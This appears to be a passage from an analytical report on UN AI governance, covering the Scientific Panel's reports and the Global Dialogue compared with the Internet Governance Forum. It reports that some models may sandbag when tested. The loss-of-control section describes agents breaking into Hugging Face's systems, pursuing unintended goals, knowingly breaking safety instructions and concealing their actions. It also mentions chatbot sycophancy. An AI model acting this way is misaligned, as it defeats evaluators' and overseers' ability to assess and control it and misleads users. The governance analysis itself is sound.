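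The caps on membership have limited countries more than large technology companies. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the most that the resolution allows. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who counts as French, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, who counts as Ethiopian. The nationality cap does little to restrain companies that hire worldwide, and the affiliation cap applies to each company separately.

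### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its members elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The Panel met in Madrid for three days in April and held more than 60 meetings online. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report, in time for the first Global Dialogue that month.

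Its main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Governments face what the members call an "evidence dilemma", in which they need evidence before they make rules but may be too late by the time they have it. Testing is part of the problem, because companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and perform below their actual ability.

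The members also described how few countries and companies control the technology. In 2025 private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

They found the clearest benefits in systems built for one task and used by institutions that already work well. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved people's sight because an existing care network could treat those who needed it. Systems that have not been adapted to local conditions can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

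The members reported conflicting results on jobs. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members took this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Reporting such disagreement partly answers the US's 2024 objection to a UN panel.

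They were less careful in writing that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", a figure they credited to the UN's trade and development agency. The number matches the Advisory Body's count, but that count covered only seven initiatives outside the UN, so the claim is much too broad.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. The members listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies and how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse biology and chemistry. They left out military AI, as the resolution requires, and took this to exclude chemical and biological risks that concern the military.

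They did not strictly follow the rule against prescribing policy. In a passage on chatbots and children, they wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a policy recommendation by most standards.

Tucker and colleagues, writing a week after the release, accepted the members' integrity but thought the report did not show that they were independent. One of these colleagues, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. The group pointed out that the Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of members' interests. The IPCC does not publish individual declarations either, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable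 database, and Tucker and colleagues wanted the Panel to be similarly open.

The Panel answers that each member has formally promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise doesn't cover financial interests. The question became more pressing in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged close ties between the Panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. By Ahmed's account, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Published declarations would let outsiders judge such claims.

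Tucker and colleagues also asked why the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk came first, and noted that this matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Their criticism of the method was fair, because the members did not explain how they had ranked their subjects. Even if the ranking is right, the members had good reason to explain it, because they repeatedly cite the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author is Bengio.

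### The argument over the definition of AI

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, made a different complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), which compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. EU legislators restored the reference to design in the AI Act of 2024. The Panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of design or objectives.

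Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out people makes it harder to ask who is responsible. The members wrote, for example, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or a habit of flattering users. He thinks that developers strengthened this habit by training on human feedback, and that executives released the result because their business depends on keeping users engaged. Countries without their own AI researchers may rely on the Panel's reports, so its wording could spread into their policies. He would prefer the Panel to follow the IPCC, which states plainly that human activity is warming the planet.

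The Panel's members said more about responsibility than this criticism suggests. Salvaggio himself quotes their statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. They also described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and noted that many decisions about training data and safeguards "sit inside private firms".

There is also a good reason not to bring back the OECD's old phrase "human-defined objectives", because the Panel has to assess systems that may pursue goals their developers never intended, and the phrase fits those systems badly. But this does not justify leaving out design. A company can design a system and still fail to predict what it will do, so the members could have used the EU's wording without weakening their argument.

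### The brief on loss of control

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. It covered the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the conclusions.

The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: an AI system has a goal its developers did not want, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. All three were present in a July incident outside a laboratory. The members concluded that stopping this incident did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable agents. They did not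 predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either.

The members concluded that the immediate cause was a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. They were more worried about training, because current methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Safeguards designed today might fail against agents that can understand and plan around them. For remedies, the members looked to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection are normal, but they doubted that these would be enough.

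In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the model. They feared that governments would look for technical fixes and neglect corporate liability, which has long been used.

Holding OpenAI liable is compatible with the Panel's account, because the environment is one of Bengio's three conditions and OpenAI was responsible for it in this case. The remaining disagreement is over whether better oversight would be enough. It might have prevented the July incident, but it is a weaker answer to the Panel's larger worry about future agents that can defeat the safeguards around them.

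Thematic briefs are quicker to produce, but Oweke had noted in June that they go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" about two months after the incident. Its members plan further briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and whether existing governance instruments work. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

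## The Global Dialogue compared with the Internet Governance Forum

The Scientific Panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue, where governments and stakeholders can discuss what to do about it. The Advisory Body had asked for such a meeting in its second recommendation. The Dialogue that governments agreed to in 2025 meets less often than the Advisory Body proposed and gives governments a larger role.

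### From recommendation 2 to resolution 79/325

The Advisory Body wanted governments and stakeholders to meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. They would compare experience, discuss the Panel's findings and develop common understandings of how to put AI rules into practice, so that countries' rules could work together. They would also voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded a state's capacity to respond.

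Paragraphs 4 to 8 of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 provide for the Global Dialogue to meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Paragraph 4 lists seven subjects, including safe AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models, but does not mention AI incidents. A government could still raise an incident as a matter of safe AI, but it would have no set channel for doing so. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at their summit in France in June 2026. Most of the countries that a UN channel would have served do not belong to the G7.

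The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary that does not need governments' approval.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. They have to take contributions from stakeholders into account, but the agreement will be among governments only. The Advisory Body had expected the mixed meeting itself to produce common understandings, so this change matters more than the loss of a second meeting each year.

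### The first meeting, in Geneva

The Global Dialogue's first co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. They spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

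The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, but official attendance counts differ. The day after the meeting, Tammsaar reported 2,200 participants and over 100 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The UN's page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 countries, so that is the safest figure for delegations. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but this describes the invitation better than the attendance.

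eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists three and a half hours of plenary time for government statements, one hour for a separate multistakeholder plenary, and an hour and a half for a closing plenary that mixed the two groups.

Stakeholders had a better chance to speak in the four thematic sessions, which covered AI's opportunities, gaps in capacity, safety and human rights. A government and a stakeholder co-chaired each session. After a panel discussion, anyone who had signed up in advance could make remarks, according to the format the UN had set out. The sessions totalled ten hours but ran two at a time, so nobody could attend more than half of them.

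Six months earlier, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The thematic sessions prevented this, but the list of government speakers still ran over from the first day into the second.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

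- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
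- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to any of these points, but views still differ on most of what a negotiator would need to settle. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs also acknowledged differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

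Even the convergence on human rights looks weaker in the national statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, but the post found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. It concludes that governments are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights. The omission suggests that human rights were not a priority for those who left them out, but it is weak evidence of opposition, since all of these governments had let the resolution, which lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects, pass without a vote.

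### The United States, China and the plans for New York

The United States took part at a low level. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to its "absence", but Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, made a statement. She stressed AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Sending an adviser to a meeting that dozens of ministers attended is consistent with the view the United States expressed in February that the Dialogue exceeds the UN's mandate.

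China has supported the UN bodies while building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Specialists whom Tanner and colleagues brought together that month noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described it as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. It is not yet a serious rival to the UN, but it has a signed agreement, whereas the Dialogue adopted no text. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that the Dialogue had "called for" such a system, but this can only refer to what speakers said.

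The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The resolution names no venue after New York and allows the Assembly to reconsider both AI bodies in the September review. The New York Dialogue could therefore be the last, although more than 500 of the written submissions contained requests for the process to continue.

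### The two forums side by side

On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF permanent, so its supporters no longer have to win a renewal every five or ten years. The Assembly adopted the change by consensus as part of the outcome of its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society.

Under paragraph 86, the review also requires the UN agencies' working group on AI to map the UN's training programmes and fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, explained this task in Geneva, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. At the same session, a UNESCO official said that only 87 of the 623 initiatives mapped involved more than one UN body. The agencies thus formally report to the Dialogue without going through the IGF.

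| | IGF | Global Dialogue | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Tunis Agenda of 2005; permanent since 2025 | Resolution 79/325; Assembly may reconsider it in 2027 | Partly: states created both, but only the IGF is permanent |
| Who may attend and speak | Anyone who registers | Governments and accredited organisations; no private individuals; some segments for governments only | No |
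| Who sets the agenda | Multistakeholder Advisory Group, from public proposals | Two ambassadors, after consultations | No |
| Work between meetings | Volunteer groups; national and regional forums | Consultations that the co-chairs run, some of them among governments only | Partly |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Largely |
| Outcome | Proceedings and summaries | Co-chairs' summary | Yes: neither meeting negotiates a text |
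| Route from discussion to decision | None that binds anyone; participants may act on what they hear | Governments seek common understandings for the 2027 review | No |

The clearest difference is in who could attend. The Dialogue, unlike the IGF, turned away people who represented only themselves. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum called it a "closed meeting" of delegates whom the organisers had checked beforehand. That is a little harsh for an event with more than 1,000 outside organisations and a public webcast, although webcast viewers could not speak.

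The Dialogue has the advantage in the last row of the table. Governments will have to decide what they agree on before the 2027 review, and what people said in Geneva may influence them. The IGF does not lead up to a comparable decision.

### Whether the IGF has changed policy

The IGF's value as a model depends partly on whether its discussions have made any difference. This is hard to establish because the discussions can influence events only through what participants do later.

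Some of the IGF's effects can be traced. One of its volunteer coalitions wrote a charter of rights for the internet, and the Council of Europe drew on it for its 2014 guide to human rights for internet users. This influence was modest, since the guide explains existing rights and creates no new ones. The spread of national and regional forums is evidence that people find the format useful, but not that governments change their policies as a result.

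However, Guterres's 2020 plan for a high-level body to carry the forum's ideas to decision-makers suggests that those ideas were not already reaching them. He set up the body in 2022 as the IGF Leadership Panel. Its vice-chair was Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel.

A panellist in Geneva praised the IGF but wanted every AI process to follow guidelines from NETmundial, a process that Brazil had led outside the UN system. On this record, the IGF is a good place to exchange ideas and find allies, but a poor choice for getting governments to agree on something by a fixed date.

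### Whether AI needed a separate forum

The same panellist argued that AI governance does not have to start from scratch. Developers build many AI models from internet data and deliver them to users online. More than twenty years of internet governance have also produced habits of cooperation between governments, companies and civil society, and a network of forums that could discuss AI. US officials had made a related suggestion in their comments on the interim report.

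This argument has limits, because many disputes over AI, such as who should pay when a system causes harm or which countries can afford enough computing power, have little to do with how the internet works. Experience with internet governance helps more with running meetings than with deciding what an AI agreement should contain.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions make the more limited request that the new co-chairs attend the next IGF, consult people there and use the results to develop the agenda for New York. The forum meets online and in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to APC (2026), more than four months before the Dialogue. Consulting people at the IGF would not require a merger or a new mandate, and it would reach people who could not get accreditation for Geneva. It would also reduce the risk that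 the two UN forums repeat the same discussion.

Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, instead called for a process that states lead and that the participation of others makes legitimate. Manger works on AI at the German foreign office but wrote in a personal capacity. The two valued the Dialogue mainly for putting more than 100 countries on an equal footing after the G7, the OECD and similar groups had largely excluded them. The IGF is less suited to this, because a small country's ministry has no more standing there than a large technology company. Another reason for governments to lead is that they have to pass any laws that follow.

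The weakness of a forum led by states is that states may not want what everyone else wants. The written submissions suggest this, since governments favoured capacity and most other groups favoured safety. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a representative survey, but they are a reason to worry about leaving the common understandings to governments alone. Mishra and Manger asked the UN to explain how outside contributions affect the outcome. After the first Dialogue, workshop participants were still asking for this, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*.

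### Complaints about participation and results

Some civil society groups at that workshop said they had no chance to engage, and described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The five coalitions reported that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and that governments and other participants had few opportunities to talk directly to each other. Their requests for New York include visa help, earlier confirmation for speakers, and a way for people who cannot attend or take the floor to contribute.

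López conceded part of this, saying that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. Tammsaar pointed to funding for participants who could not otherwise travel, but acknowledged criticism that the organisers could not accommodate every member state. The written consultation was more inclusive. Civil society sent the largest share of the submissions, and more than half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research group.

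Aneja and Gupta are more critical of the results. They argue that researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms discussed in Geneva, so another conversation adds little unless it leads to obligations for companies and governments. They want mandatory disclosure, enforceable limits on the most harmful uses, and permanent regional meetings with the money and authority to shape the agenda. They also complain that the Dialogue largely ignored the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance.

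The organisers have good reason to leave out war, because the resolution confines the Dialogue to civilian AI. That limit does not excuse the neglect of domestic surveillance, which fits easily under human rights. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no enforcement powers, and the American position makes it unlikely that governments will agree to add them soon. But Aneja and Gupta also suggest that the Dialogue help governments and campaigners with practical tools, such as rules for public purchasing and systems for reporting incidents. Governments could adopt these at home without waiting for a treaty. Incident reporting would also restore part of recommendation 2.

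A more favourable view is that a first meeting should be judged by what it makes possible. Some of the specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion called the outcome "glass-half-full" and saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the talk abstract. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes both reactions to the inclusion of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

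Critics and supporters also disagree about where agreement would be most useful. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! think universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. Aneja and Gupta object to treating more access as good in itself, because this ignores who profits and whether AI works in the places that receive it. The co-chairs' summary partly addresses their objection by calling for capacity as well as access. Either aim would need funding, for example from the proposed global fund.
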